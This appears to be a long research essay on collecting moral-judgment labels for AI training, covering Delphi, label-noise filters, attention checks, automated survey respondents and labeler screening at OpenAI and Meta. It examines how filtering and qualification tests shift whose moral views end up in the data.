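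The survey comparison is a better defense of the dataset than of the model. A survey reports what share of a named population holds a view, whereas Delphi outputs "it's wrong" without giving a share or a population. The marbles comparison, like the argument from Condorcet's theorem, fails if most people share a prejudice. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowds have shared prejudices, which is why they want principles to correct the crowd. They also concede that testing Delphi against majority votes is a prescriptive choice, and that no model can represent every viewpoint at once.

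Delphi's developers later moved away from relying on one label per item. For a new model, Delphi+, they selected 78,131 questions that people had asked on the website, many about race, gender and other identities. At least three raters reviewed Delphi's answer to each question, and the developers kept differing answers in the training data. They then tested both models on whether 213 groups of people have each of 38 human rights. The error rate fell from 1.3% for Delphi to 0.7% for Delphi+. The new data covered different subjects as well as keeping disagreement, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

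The 2025 version describes Delphi more modestly, as a system that predicts the moral judgments of participants in the United States, and acknowledges that they were mainly educated and white. It also tests a hybrid of Delphi and ten moral rules such as "do not kill". The hybrid did better on deliberately difficult cases but matched the Norm Bank slightly less often. Some loss is expected when the crowd's labels are the test, because correcting the crowd then counts as a mistake.

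In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) adapted psychologists' morality questionnaires to look for the values behind Delphi's verdicts. Delphi's answers put the most weight on care and fairness and the least on loyalty to one's group. They favored treating everyone's welfare equally, but rejected every scenario in which someone caused harm for a greater good. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi tends to mirror the values associated with the groups who labeled its data, here younger North Americans. They had no version of Delphi trained on other people's labels, so some of this pattern may come from the text used in its earlier training. Still, leaving out disputed cases didn't make the model neutral between moral outlooks.

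### Cleaning moral-foundation labels

In *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) tested whether dropping disputed items helps models learn. They used three datasets, one each of tweets, news articles and Reddit comments, in which raters had marked moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. They compared two filters with removing the same amount of data at random.

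One filter drops whole items with high entropy, a measure of how widely the labels are spread:

entropy = −Σ *P*(label) × log *P*(label)

Here *P*(label) is a label's share of all the labels on the item. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is 0 when all five raters choose the same label, 0.72 for a 4–1 split and 0.97 for a 3–2 split. On items with two options, the four-out-of-five rule is therefore equivalent to an entropy cut-off between 0.72 and 0.97.

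Entropy doesn't always measure disagreement, because raters could mark several concerns in the same tweet. If every rater marked both "harm" and "cheating", they would agree perfectly, but the entropy would be 1. Mokhberian and colleagues give the example of a tweet about Freddie Gray, who died after police arrested him. Its ten labels covered six categories, including harm, cheating and betrayal, and the researchers say the tweet does contain several moral dimensions. An entropy filter would remove it because it is morally complex.

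The other filter drops single labels and can leave the rest of the item's labels in place. It uses the silhouette coefficient, which compares two distances:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

Software converts each text to a point, placing texts with similar meanings close together. *a* is the average distance to other texts with the same label, and *b* is the average distance to texts with the nearest alternative label. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5, the score is −0.375, which suggests that the label doesn't fit. If a rater labels a post as betrayal but raters labeled similar posts only as harm, the betrayal label will tend to get a low score. Like the agreement scores used to filter raters, the score can flag either a mistake or an unusual but considered reading.

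| Collection | Dropping high-entropy items | Dropping low-silhouette labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Helped | Helped |
| Reddit comments | Helped slightly | Helped |
| News articles | Did not help | Helped |

Mokhberian and colleagues attribute the news result to how that collection was made. Each rater looked for one assigned concern and highlighted the passages that expressed it. Two raters with different assignments could mark the same sentence and seem to disagree, although neither had rejected the other's answer. Many other passages had only one highlight, so their entropy was 0 even if the highlight was a mistake.

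"Helped" here means that the trained model matched more of the majority labels in a held-out test set. But the researchers filtered the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so the test set lost its difficult cases too. Suppose a model matches 90% of labels on 800 clear posts and 50% on 200 disputed ones, so it scores 82% overall. Deleting the disputed posts from the test set raises the score to 90% without any change to the model.

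Removing items at random doesn't correct for this, because it leaves the remaining test as hard as before. The silhouette filter also makes the test easier, because it removes labels that don't fit the pattern of similar texts, and a language model can predict the remaining labels more easily. The models may also have learned better from cleaner data, but these results can't separate the two effects. A fairer comparison would be to train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then test both on the same unfiltered items, preferably using every rater's label and not just the majority's.

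Mokhberian and colleagues recognize that their filters could affect some groups more than others. They suggest balancing removals across demographic groups or giving priority to keeping minorities' labels. They also encourage work on models that don't need to combine everyone's labels into one label.

### When uncontroversial cases are enough

A developer who only wants to know whether a model has basic moral competence can reasonably use a consensus filter, because errors on clear cases are easier to interpret. Nearly everyone will agree that a model has failed if it approves of kicking a dog, but we can't conclude much from its approval of insincere praise unless we know whose view it was supposed to match.

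Undisputed cases can also reveal that a model gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues gave one model a sentence in which the narrator advised Lauren to have her ovaries sterilized "to improve the gene pool". The model put the probability that this was clearly wrong at 55%. Changing the name to Ruth lowered it to 46%. People can recognize that the name shouldn't matter without settling a moral controversy.

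A consensus filter can also help developers find the near-unanimous items they need to check raters. A cheap five-person filter could pick out candidates, and developers could then pay for more labels on those alone.

People probably agree on enough moral cases to fill a dataset that leaves out the disputed ones. Jiang and colleagues (2025) cite work in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that finds important similarities between people's moral systems. A developer might also rather teach a model nothing about capital punishment than teach it the majority's answer as fact.

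A model with no training on disputed questions can still answer them. If it has learned only the labels "wrong" and "not wrong", it will give one of them when someone asks about mercy killing, though nothing in its training labels indicates that people disagree. A consensus filter is therefore better suited to a test of clear cases than to training a model that the public can ask about anything.

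Developers can avoid some of this loss by setting disputed items aside instead of deleting them. Hendrycks and colleagues did this with the disputed Reddit anecdotes, which they released without a right-or-wrong label. If developers published every rejected item with its votes, others could train a model to recognize disputed questions. They could also check whether the filter had rejected confusing sentences or real moral disagreements.

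## Attention checks

Developers can test directly whether raters are reading the questions, instead of scoring raters by their agreement with others. They usually do this by adding questions with known answers. They can also ask about the same thing twice or record how long raters take.

| Check | Example | What passing suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed answer | "For this one, please choose 'acceptable'" | The rater read that question |
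| Hidden instruction | A long story that tells raters, near the end, to click a logo instead of answering | The rater read the whole text |
| Factual question | "Was the bottle of water already open?" | The rater read the item and understood it |
| Repeated item | The same act described as "acceptable" on one page and "unacceptable" on another | The rater read both versions |
| Response time | At least 90 seconds on a 300-word story | The rater had time to read |

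None of these checks tests whether raters give their own judgment, which a valid response also requires.

Questions that tell people which answer to give are easy to write and can exclude many people. In an American survey from 2023, *Perceptions of ultra-processed foods, food processing and food healthfulness*, people had to mark "somewhat agree" on one line and "strongly disagree" on another, and pick the word in a list that was not a color ("penguins"). The researchers removed 2,227 of the 9,835 people who started (23%) for failing a check. The Prolific study of everyday dilemmas described earlier removed fewer than 1% of those who finished.

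Raters who pick between two labels at random will pass a check that tells them which one to choose half the time. They are much less likely to pass by chance if the check uses a slider. In *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, one check began like the real questions, about an impartial expert's view of a government policy, and then told participants to answer 73.

Hidden instructions can make it almost impossible to pass an attention check by luck. In *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, Rettig and Blom (2024) put one in a text about Germany leaving the European Union. It told people to click the survey's logo instead of answering the question below. The logo normally does nothing, so anyone who clicked it had almost certainly read the instruction.

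Factual questions also test understanding. Rettig and Blom note that comprehension tends to rise with education, so a developer who drops everyone who answers one incorrectly may lose attentive people with less schooling.

Repeated items work best when they make opposite claims. In *Surviving the screens*, Blatte and Schaffner (2026) flagged people in the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, who supported both allowing abortion as a matter of choice and banning it in all circumstances, or both increasing and decreasing police numbers by 10%. Between 4% and 6% contradicted themselves, depending on the year, although the survey company had already dropped people who rushed, skipped too many questions or kept giving the same answer. This check missed careless people who opposed all four proposals, so Blatte and Schaffner estimate that it caught between 44% and 75% of the inattentive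 people left after the company's screening.

Contradictory pairs suit moral datasets because raters with opposing views, such as supporters and opponents of abortion, can both pass. The pairs need careful wording, because an attentive rater who thinks every option in a dilemma is wrong might agree both that it would be wrong to do something and that it would be wrong not to. Repeating an item word for word is less suitable because attentive people sometimes change their answers to difficult cases, as the kidney study showed.

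Measuring response times requires no extra effort from raters, but it can't reliably distinguish fast reading from skipping. Rettig and Blom compared their hidden instruction with a cut-off of 300 milliseconds per word. The two measures gave different results for 17% of the 4,026 people in the experiment. About 10% of the sample responded faster than the cut-off but followed the instruction. Of this group, 44% were highly educated, compared with 33% of the whole sample. Another 7% took long enough but missed the instruction.

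### Checks with a moral answer

Some checks rely on a moral claim that nearly everyone accepts. *The Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), a psychological test of which moral concerns matter to people, has two questions that serve only to catch inattentive people. The first is how relevant "whether or not someone was good at math" is to right and wrong, and the second is whether it is better to do good than to do bad.

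Hardly any moral outlook treats mathematical ability as relevant, so the math question should exclude very few people for their views. The statement about doing good is riskier, because an attentive person might reject it if they think "good" and "bad" only express feelings.

The problem grows as the required verdict becomes more specific. Suppose a developer removes every rater who doesn't say that torturing a puppy for fun is wrong. This removes a rater who reads the item carefully and disagrees, but keeps one who clicks "wrong" on everything. The developer also can't later report as a finding that all raters condemned cruelty to animals, because the check guaranteed that result.

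Near-unanimous moral items can still provide evidence of carelessness, as explained in the discussion of agreement scores, but a developer who uses them is filtering by agreement and should say so. An item that instructs raters to choose a particular answer avoids this problem and looks just like a moral item. For instance, a story about a borrowed ladder could end with an instruction to choose "wrong" regardless of the rater's opinion. The story should be mild, because some people might refuse to call cruelty acceptable even when told to. Rettig and Blom cite research in which a small but noticeable share of people deliberately ignored such instructions, and more people complied when researchers explained the reason for the check.

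### Luck and slips

Even an attention check without moral content sometimes misclassifies raters, because careless raters can pass by luck and attentive raters can fail by mistake. Suppose 80% of raters are attentive and pass a check 90% of the time, while the other 20% are careless and pass it 30% of the time. Then 22% of all raters fail, and more than a third of those who fail were paying attention.

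Adding checks helps or hurts depending on the rule for combining them:

| Rule | Attentive raters removed | Careless raters kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a single check | 10% | 30% |
| Pass all three checks | 27% | 3% |
| Pass at least two of three | 3% | 22% |

Requiring raters to pass two of three checks removes more careless raters and keeps more attentive ones than a single check does. Requiring all three removes nearly all careless raters, but also more than a quarter of attentive ones. These figures assume that, within each group, passing one check doesn't change the chance of passing another.

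In practice, developers don't know how often attentive and inattentive raters pass each check. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) shows that three checks are enough to estimate these rates. Three pass-or-fail checks produce eight possible patterns of results. The shares of raters with each pattern add up to 100%, so seven of the shares are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the share of raters who are attentive, and each check's pass rate among attentive and inattentive raters. Two checks would give only three independent shares for five unknowns.

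The method's two main assumptions are that attentive people pass each check more often than inattentive people do, and that errors on different checks are unrelated after accounting for whether someone was attentive and for recorded characteristics such as age.

Nakamura and Imai applied this to a 2011 online experiment by Adam Berinsky and colleagues that used four checks. One check asked people for their favorite color but told them to select both red and green. Among the 376 people in the reanalysis, pass rates ran from 69% to 81%, and the correlations between checks were only 0.41 to 0.47. If every check had measured attention perfectly, the same people would have passed all four and the correlations would have been 1.

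The experiment tested whether news coverage affects tolerance of a Ku Klux Klan rally at a university. People who read an article stressing public safety were 35.9 percentage points less likely to allow the rally than people who read one stressing free speech. The gap was 39.7 points among those who passed all four checks. Nakamura and Imai estimate that it was 47.9 points among people who were actually attentive, using the first three checks and assuming that the articles had no average effect on inattentive people. Their 95% interval, 34.2 to 61.6 points, includes both other estimates, so the difference between the methods is suggestive at best.

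Nakamura and Imai found clearer evidence of overly strict checking in an experiment on spotting false news. They estimate that 84% of people who had read a set of tips had taken in the advice, but only 66% answered all three factual questions about it correctly.

In moral labeling, the assumption that a rater's errors on different checks are unrelated is often doubtful. An attentive second-language speaker may struggle with all three checks because of the language, and the method tends to classify that person as inattentive unless the developer has recorded their language and adjusted for it.

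The method also estimates shares and averages, so it can't identify which individuals were careless. But a developer could use it to correct an average without removing anyone. With the pass rates in the earlier example, about 92% of raters who pass one check are attentive, compared with 36% of those who fail. If 31.5% of the passing raters and 42.7% of the failing ones call an act wrong, then an estimated 30% of attentive raters and 50% of careless ones do. This works only if attentive raters who fail have the same moral views as attentive raters who pass.

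### Who fails

Rettig and Blom have some of the best evidence on how text length affects attention checks, because their panel recruited people at random from the German population. They randomly varied the length of the text containing the instruction, from 58 to 347 words. The share of people who followed it fell from 79% with the shortest text to 41% with the longest. A developer who puts checks in long moral stories should therefore expect many more failures than one who puts them in single sentences.

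Older people, women and people with more education passed more often. With other characteristics held constant, women's odds of passing were 40% higher than men's, and highly educated people's odds were about double those of people with little education. New panel members also did better than people who had been answering the panel's surveys for four to six years, so experienced raters aren't necessarily attentive.

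Removing everyone who failed would have raised the share of women from 48.2% to 51.6% and lowered the share of people with little education from 15.5% to 13.2%. Some of those who failed may still have given valid opinions, because anyone could answer the question about EU membership without reading the text above it. Raters in a moral judgment dataset, however, need to read the story to judge it.

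Other studies disagree about who fails attention checks. According to Blatte and Schaffner, a 2014 study by Berinsky and colleagues found more failures among people who were young, Black, male or less educated, and a 2019 study supported this. Rettig and Blom say the 2014 study found barely any difference by education, and they cite other work that found no difference by age or gender.

In *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*, Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues (2021) paid 564 of the platform's top-rated American workers more than $22 an hour to complete a survey, yet 22% failed at least one attention check. The paper is the clearest contrary result, because failure had almost no link with age, gender, income or race, though only 27 of the workers were Black, so the study could easily have missed a racial difference. Three quarters of those who failed had failed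 an "honesty check", which required them to "strongly agree" that they had paid sufficient attention, so a worker who chose "agree" would also have failed.

Layout also affects who passes. YouGov, a polling company, randomly varied the position and format of a check in a survey that took about eight minutes. The pass rate was about 7 percentage points higher when the check came late in the survey, and also about 7 points higher when no line break separated the instruction from the question. The line break mattered most on small screens, where people may not see the whole question at once. YouGov notes that younger, poorer and less educated people are more likely to answer on phones, so a badly formatted check can remove more of them. In Rettig and Blom's experiment, however, smartphone users passed more often than people on other devices.

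Some checks are confusing. Morning Consult, another polling company, found that 3–6% of people failed simple tasks such as a math problem, but more than half failed a check that told them to select one item, then to ignore that instruction and select two.

These studies used surveys about politics, products and similar subjects, and none tested raters labeling moral cases. Raters who label hundreds of items may tire or learn to spot the checks in ways that a single survey doesn't show.

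Uneven failure rates are a reason to exclude raters carefully, but keeping everyone can also harm minorities. Blatte and Schaffner found that people who said yes to a single question about belonging to a minority group were more likely to contradict themselves elsewhere. Suppose 1% of raters belong to a small religion and another 2% click "yes" on every question, including the one about membership. Two thirds of the apparent members would be careless raters, so a developer trying to preserve that religion's moral views would mostly record careless answers.

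Psychologists also disagree about how much careless answers matter. *Careless Responding* argues that leaving them in will often create or inflate findings. *Can carelessness be captured?* (2019) found that carelessness did not consistently predict people's attitudes toward unfamiliar groups, and advises caution about removing participants.

### When one group fails more often

Suppose group A makes up 80% of raters and passes a check 90% of the time, while group B makes up 20% and passes 60% of the time. For every 1,000 raters, 720 from A and 120 from B remain. B's share falls from 20% to 120/840, or 14.3%.

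Now suppose 30% of A and 70% of B call a certain act wrong, and that within each group, those who pass and those who fail have the same views. The share of all raters who call it wrong is

- before the check: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%
- after the check: 0.857 × 30% + 0.143 × 70% = 35.7%

The change is B's lost share multiplied by the difference between the groups' views, which is 5.7% of 40 points, or about 2.3 points. If the groups had the same views, the check would not change the result.

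A shift of 2.3 points is smaller than the margin of error for a single item, which is about 3 points with 1,000 raters. But random errors on different items tend to cancel out, while this shift favors A's view on every item where the groups differ. A model trained to predict the share of raters who chose each answer could learn the shift.

If the developer uses majority vote, the shift can change the label only for items near an even split. Suppose 45% of A and 73% of B call another act wrong. Before the check, 50.6% of all raters call it wrong, so the label is "wrong". After the check, only 49.0% do, so the label becomes "not wrong".

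Small panels are more likely to lose all their labels from group B. If five raters label each item, about 33% of items have no label from group B before the attention check and 46% have none after it.

The developer can restore the original balance by giving each remaining rater a weight equal to their group's original share divided by its share after the check. The weights are 0.8/0.857 = 0.93 for A and 0.2/0.143 = 1.4 for B, and they return the weighted share who call the first act wrong to 38%. If the original pool was lopsided, the developer can replace the original shares with each group's share of the target population.

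This correction requires the developer to know who belongs to B, and it assumes that B's remaining raters represent the ones who were removed. Suppose all the raters in B are attentive, but those who fail the check are less fluent in English and come from more traditional communities. If 60% of those who pass and 85% of those who fail call the act wrong, B's overall figure is still 70%. But reweighting now gives a total of 36%, because it uses the passing raters' 60% for the whole group. Reweighting also can't supply B's view of an item that nobody from B labeled. Fixing the check so that attentive people pass it avoids both problems.

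### Chatbots and automated respondents

Attention checks are designed to catch people who don't read, but a rater can now ask a chatbot to read and answer for them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Copying and pasting is a common way to use a chatbot, but it doesn't prove that someone used one.

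Software can also complete a whole survey without help. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of attention checks. It followed instructions, solved logic puzzles and evaded "reverse shibboleths", which are questions that machines tend to answer better than people. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that language models are good at following complex instructions, which is what many attention checks test.

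A strict check can therefore increase the share of automated labels. Suppose 5% of raters are automated and nearly always pass, while people pass at the rates that Rettig and Blom found. With the shortest text, automated raters would make up about 6% of the remaining raters. With the longest, they would make up about 11%, because more people would fail.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey's checks doesn't show that automated respondents can survive on a real platform. Such respondents would also need accounts with a believable history and ways to evade checks on identity, devices and behavior. The reply criticizes Westwood for withholding code and for not separating people who get help from chatbots from fully automated respondents. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company. The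 journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests worked well, and an ordinary attention check was not among them. The five checked for unnatural typing, superhuman knowledge, signs of automated browsing, and obedience to instructions in transparent text that only software could read. Following the transparent instruction counts as failing, whereas following a hidden instruction in an ordinary attention check counts as passing.

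Every commercial agent given only simple instructions failed at least one of the five tests, but so did 2.4% of the people tested in person. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits through Mechanical Turk. The Prolific rate was not significantly higher than the in-person rate. Some online failures may have come from people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

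One agent, whose designer knew all the tests, was never caught. It cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1, so it was not yet profitable. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests regularly so that designers can't prepare for them.

In an article by the Association for Psychological Science, a researcher named Litman says that many apparent bots are people abroad who speak little English and fill out surveys for money. These people may label items without understanding them, and a chatbot could now help them pass attention checks.

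Zhang and colleagues also show that these responses can change an average moral rating. They asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys, with higher ratings meaning more ethical. Responses that failed the AI tests averaged 2.47, compared with 1.04 for the rest. Mechanical Turk responses averaged 2.33, while those from people tested in person averaged 0.86. When the researchers excluded the responses that failed, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

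Excluding those responses makes sense if software chose the ratings. But people who see nothing wrong with using AI are presumably more likely to use it, so some of the high ratings may have been sincere. On this question, even a perfect test for AI use would disproportionately remove people who think using AI is acceptable.

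## Qualification tests

Attention checks catch careless raters during a task, but developers can also screen people before it starts. They use three kinds of screening. The first admits people based on their country, how many tasks they have done, or how much of their past work clients approved. The second tests whether people understand the instructions. The third admits people who give the same answers the researchers would. Only the third openly selects people by their moral judgments, but the other two can do so indirectly.

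### Record gates

Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, used a typical filter on workers' track records when recruiting from Mechanical Turk for a study of hate speech. Workers had to be in the United States, have completed more than 1,000 tasks and have an approval rate above 95%. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, required an approval rate of at least 99% for a study of text summaries.

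A worker's approval rate depends on what earlier clients chose to approve, so it may not be morally neutral. One worker told Hettiachchi and colleagues that being subjective was "a big no-no" because many clients refuse to pay for work on subjective grounds. Another put personal values ahead of the instructions and sometimes got into trouble for it.

A few such rejections can put a rater below a strict approval threshold. Suppose two raters have each done 1,000 tasks, and clients rejected five of each rater's tasks for ordinary slips, so both have a 99.5% approval rate. Now suppose 200 of the tasks were moral judgments, the second rater dissented on 60 of them, and clients also rejected six of those dissents. The second rater then has 11 rejections and a 98.9% approval rate, which fails a 99% threshold but easily passes a 95% one. Raters with very long records are at less risk, and one experienced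 worker told the interviewers that their status gave them some power to take their own stance.

A high approval rate is also weak evidence that a worker is paying attention. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 62 of the 200 workers failed an attention check, although all had approval rates of at least 99%.

### The Moral Integrity Corpus

Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) screened raters for *The Moral Integrity Corpus* by track record and comprehension. The raters read a question and a chatbot's reply, then wrote a "rule of thumb", a short moral rule that explains what is right or wrong about the reply. They also marked which moral foundations the rule appealed to, choosing from the five described earlier plus liberty.

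To qualify, workers had to be in the United States and answer at least six of seven questions correctly. For the first six, they chose the moral foundation that best fitted a given rule. For the seventh, they chose which of four statements was a proper rule of thumb. If the first six offered all six foundations as options, someone answering at random would pass about once in 5,500 attempts.

No question was about whether candidates agreed with a rule. Someone who sees nothing wrong with lying can still say which foundation "Lying is wrong" appeals to. But the keyed answer was loyalty, and many thoughtful people would say that lying is wrong because it hurts people. The key also put sharing medical information without permission under authority, though others might again see harm. A candidate who chose care for both would have failed the test on those two answers alone.

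Both answers scored as correct follow from the written definitions that Ziems and colleagues gave their workers, which list lying under betrayal and privacy under authority. The test therefore measured whether people could apply the researchers' scheme, but it could still favor people who already thought in similar terms. Some psychologists have proposed honesty as a separate foundation, but the researchers did not include it, so a candidate who saw lying as a matter of honesty had no matching option.

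Workers who passed entered a staging round of about 100 tasks. One of the researchers checked every submission, explained mistakes and discussed them by email. Workers moved on to the main task after completing at least four tasks in a row correctly. The written criteria concerned the form of a rule, which had to contain a judgment and an action and make sense out of context. For example, "It is wrong to abuse your kids" was acceptable, but a statistic about misbehaving children was not.

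Someone applying such criteria could mistake a repugnant rule for a badly written one, but the dataset shows that raters didn't have to share one moral view to qualify. In response to a chatbot that claimed to smoke marijuana, raters wrote both that it is bad to use harmful substances and that it is okay to try recreational drugs. Raters could also search rules from Social-Chem-101 for examples, which may have made their own rules more similar to those of earlier raters.

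The main task had 186 raters, whom Ziems and colleagues describe as primarily liberal. The conservative-leaning raters, about 25% of the pool, wrote 22% of the annotations. Ziems and colleagues deserve credit for asking raters about their politics, which the makers of other popular moral datasets had not done. The answers matter for the data because liberal raters put more weight on care and fairness than on the other foundations, while conservatives weighted the five original foundations more evenly.

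The 25% figure describes who got in, and can't show whether the gate treated conservatives differently, because the politics of the people who failed are unknown. Very different tests could have produced the same pool:

| Conservatives among candidates | Their pass rate compared with other candidates' | Conservatives among those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | Twice as high | 25% |
| 25% | The same | 25% |
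| 40% | Half as high | 25% |

The middle row is plausible, since crowdworkers are often liberal to begin with. But even equal pass rates wouldn't prove the test was neutral, because it might have admitted the conservatives whose moral thinking was closest to the researchers'. To find out, a developer would have to record candidates' views before the test and compare those who passed with those who failed.

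### InstructGPT's labeler screening

In 2022, OpenAI screened raters by their verdicts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. An earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), explained its task to a labeling company through instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made themselves. They acknowledged that their questions had no unambiguous right answer and that low agreement made quality control harder.

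Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, compared candidates' answers with their own before hiring about 40 contractors. An appendix lists four criteria:

| Criterion | How the researchers assessed it | Soft cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging sensitive text | Agreement with the researchers' labels | 75% |
| Ranking a model's outputs by quality | Agreement with the researchers' rankings | 75% |
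| Writing replies to sensitive prompts | The researchers' rating of each reply from 1 to 7 | 6 |
| Recognizing sensitive speech about different groups | The candidate's own account of which topics and groups they could cover | None |

The cut-offs were soft, and the researchers used their judgment to make the final choice from anonymized data. They added the fourth criterion because they wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, but they could not legally hire by demographics.

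The first two criteria, agreement on which texts are sensitive and agreement on rankings, select for different things. "Sensitive" meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political or judgmental text. Whether a text could upset someone is partly a question of fact, and a candidate can answer it correctly without being upset. Agreement on rankings depends more on sharing the researchers' tastes and values, because no such fact determines which of two acceptable replies is better overall.

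The 75% cut-off was also demanding. Ouyang and colleagues report that researchers on an earlier summarization project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, although their task was different.

OpenAI also hired labelers from the same vendors without screening them, to test whether InstructGPT suited people outside the selected group. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened labelers did. They also agreed with one another more often, at 77.3% compared with 72.6% for the screened labelers. Screening therefore did not visibly make the group more uniform, although the unscreened labelers contributed no training data and the two figures may come from different labeling work.

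This is some evidence that the model is generally useful, but little evidence about its morals. GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions, so people with opposing moral views could easily agree that InstructGPT was better. Only 1.1% of the prompts used to train the reward model, which predicts labelers' preferences, were requests for a moral judgment. The researchers also had only one labeler's answer for most comparisons, so they couldn't tell whether a second admitted labeler would have disagreed.

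Ouyang and colleagues say that their model learned the preferences of their labelers, of OpenAI's customers and of the researchers themselves, and they don't claim that any of these groups is the right source. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, each at 22%. A qualification test written by researchers in one country can therefore admit people of varied nationalities while still selecting, within each nationality, those who answer most like the researchers.

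### How sharply a verdict gate selects

Meta described a stricter screening process in *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on a family of chatbots. Candidates took four tests. One measured grammar, reading and writing. Another had 42 questions, some on sensitive topics, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. In a third, they graded and ranked chatbot answers and had to match the Meta team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions.

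A cut-off like the last one turns modest differences of opinion into large differences in who gets in. If a candidate has the same chance of agreeing on each question, and the questions are independent, the chances of passing are:

| How often the candidate agrees with the team in general | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 81% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 75% | 8% |

Suppose half of the candidates come from a community whose members agree with the team 90% of the time, and half from one whose members agree 75% of the time. About 91% of the raters who pass the test will come from the first community. The second will supply only about 9%, even though its members agree with the team on most questions. Chance also affects who is admitted, because a candidate who agrees 85% of the time passes on about half of all attempts.

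The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) described agreement with other labelers and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria for screening labelers.

It is harder to find out what laboratories do now. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, including their instructions to data workers. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may reflect new questions and newly added companies, but most companies scored in both years also did worse, and some had stopped publishing information they used to release. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Current tests may therefore differ a lot from those of 2022 and 2023, and outsiders have little way to check.

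Annotators for *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a project that evaluates Russian-speaking models, took an exam before the main task. When their score differed from the reference answer, a supervisor read their comments to judge how serious the discrepancy was. This lets candidates justify unusual answers, but the supervisor still decides which justifications to accept.

### Whether qualified raters are right

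Raters who pass a strict test often agree, and developers may take this as a sign that the raters' labels are correct. Zhang and colleagues tested both agreement and correctness in a task where correct answers are easier to establish than in moral judgment.

In one study, candidates judged three summaries on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the summary was grammatical and whether it captured the main points. Only those who passed an attention check and differed from the researchers on at most one answer went on to a longer task meant to test stamina. Of 200 candidates, 26 qualified and 12 finished the longer task.

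Eight of the 12 then completed a new task, rating how far two summaries contained the same information. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 workers who had not gone through the selection.

It isn't clear that the qualification procedure made the labels more correct. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between the selected workers' ratings and those of experts was 0.03. The 95% interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the result is compatible with strong agreement, no agreement or strong disagreement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their procedure may not guarantee correctness. In the stamina task, the selected workers agreed with one another more than three specialists did, but this may only mean that the workers had learned to use the scale in the same way.

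Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) warn in *Collect, Measure, Repeat* that agreement scores measure consistency rather than quality. When agreement jumps among raters judging summaries, a developer can at least compare the raters with experts or reread the text, but there is no equivalent check for moral items.

### Whether raters set their beliefs aside

Screening raters by their verdicts would matter less if raters followed instructions regardless of their own beliefs. Hettiachchi and colleagues examined whether they do in a study of 109 workers who labeled tweets for hate speech against women. Two of the researchers had already labeled the tweets, and a third, an expert in discrimination and free-speech law, had resolved their disagreements.

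Each worker did two rounds with different tweets. In the first, they chose between "hate speech" and "not hate speech". In the second, they could also choose among five kinds of hate speech, with a description and two examples of each. The table shows how often they matched the experts on whether a tweet was hateful:

| Political leaning | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 70.3% | 68.7% |
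| Center | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| Right | 62.6% | 53.6% |

The more detailed categories didn't close the gap between left-leaning workers and the rest, and agreement among workers hardly rose (alpha was 0.149 in the first round and 0.161 in the second). In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines raised agreement sharply but a short definition did not, and the brief category descriptions used here were probably closer to the short definition. All workers did the rounds in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have affected the second.

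Unexpectedly, right-leaning workers called more tweets hateful than left-leaning workers did, 41.5% compared with 28.9% in the first round. The experts called 36% hateful. A test that required workers to match the experts would have removed more centrists and conservatives, in many cases because they called more tweets hateful than the experts did. It could also have admitted a careless worker who always answered "not hate speech". The experts gave that answer for 90 of the 140 tweets, so this worker would have matched them about 64% of the time, more often than the average centrist or right-leaning worker.

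Hettiachchi and colleagues also gave the workers a questionnaire about moral identity. Workers who scored higher on "moral integrity", the desire to act consistently with one's principles, matched the experts less often (a correlation of −0.55 in the second round). The researchers suggest that matching the experts requires people to suppress their own values, which is harder for people with strong principles. If so, a test that selects raters for agreement with experts would tend to exclude those most committed to their moral views. But the same workers also labeled more tweets as hateful, which lowers anyone's agreement with the experts when most tweets are not hateful, so their commitment to principle may not be the cause.

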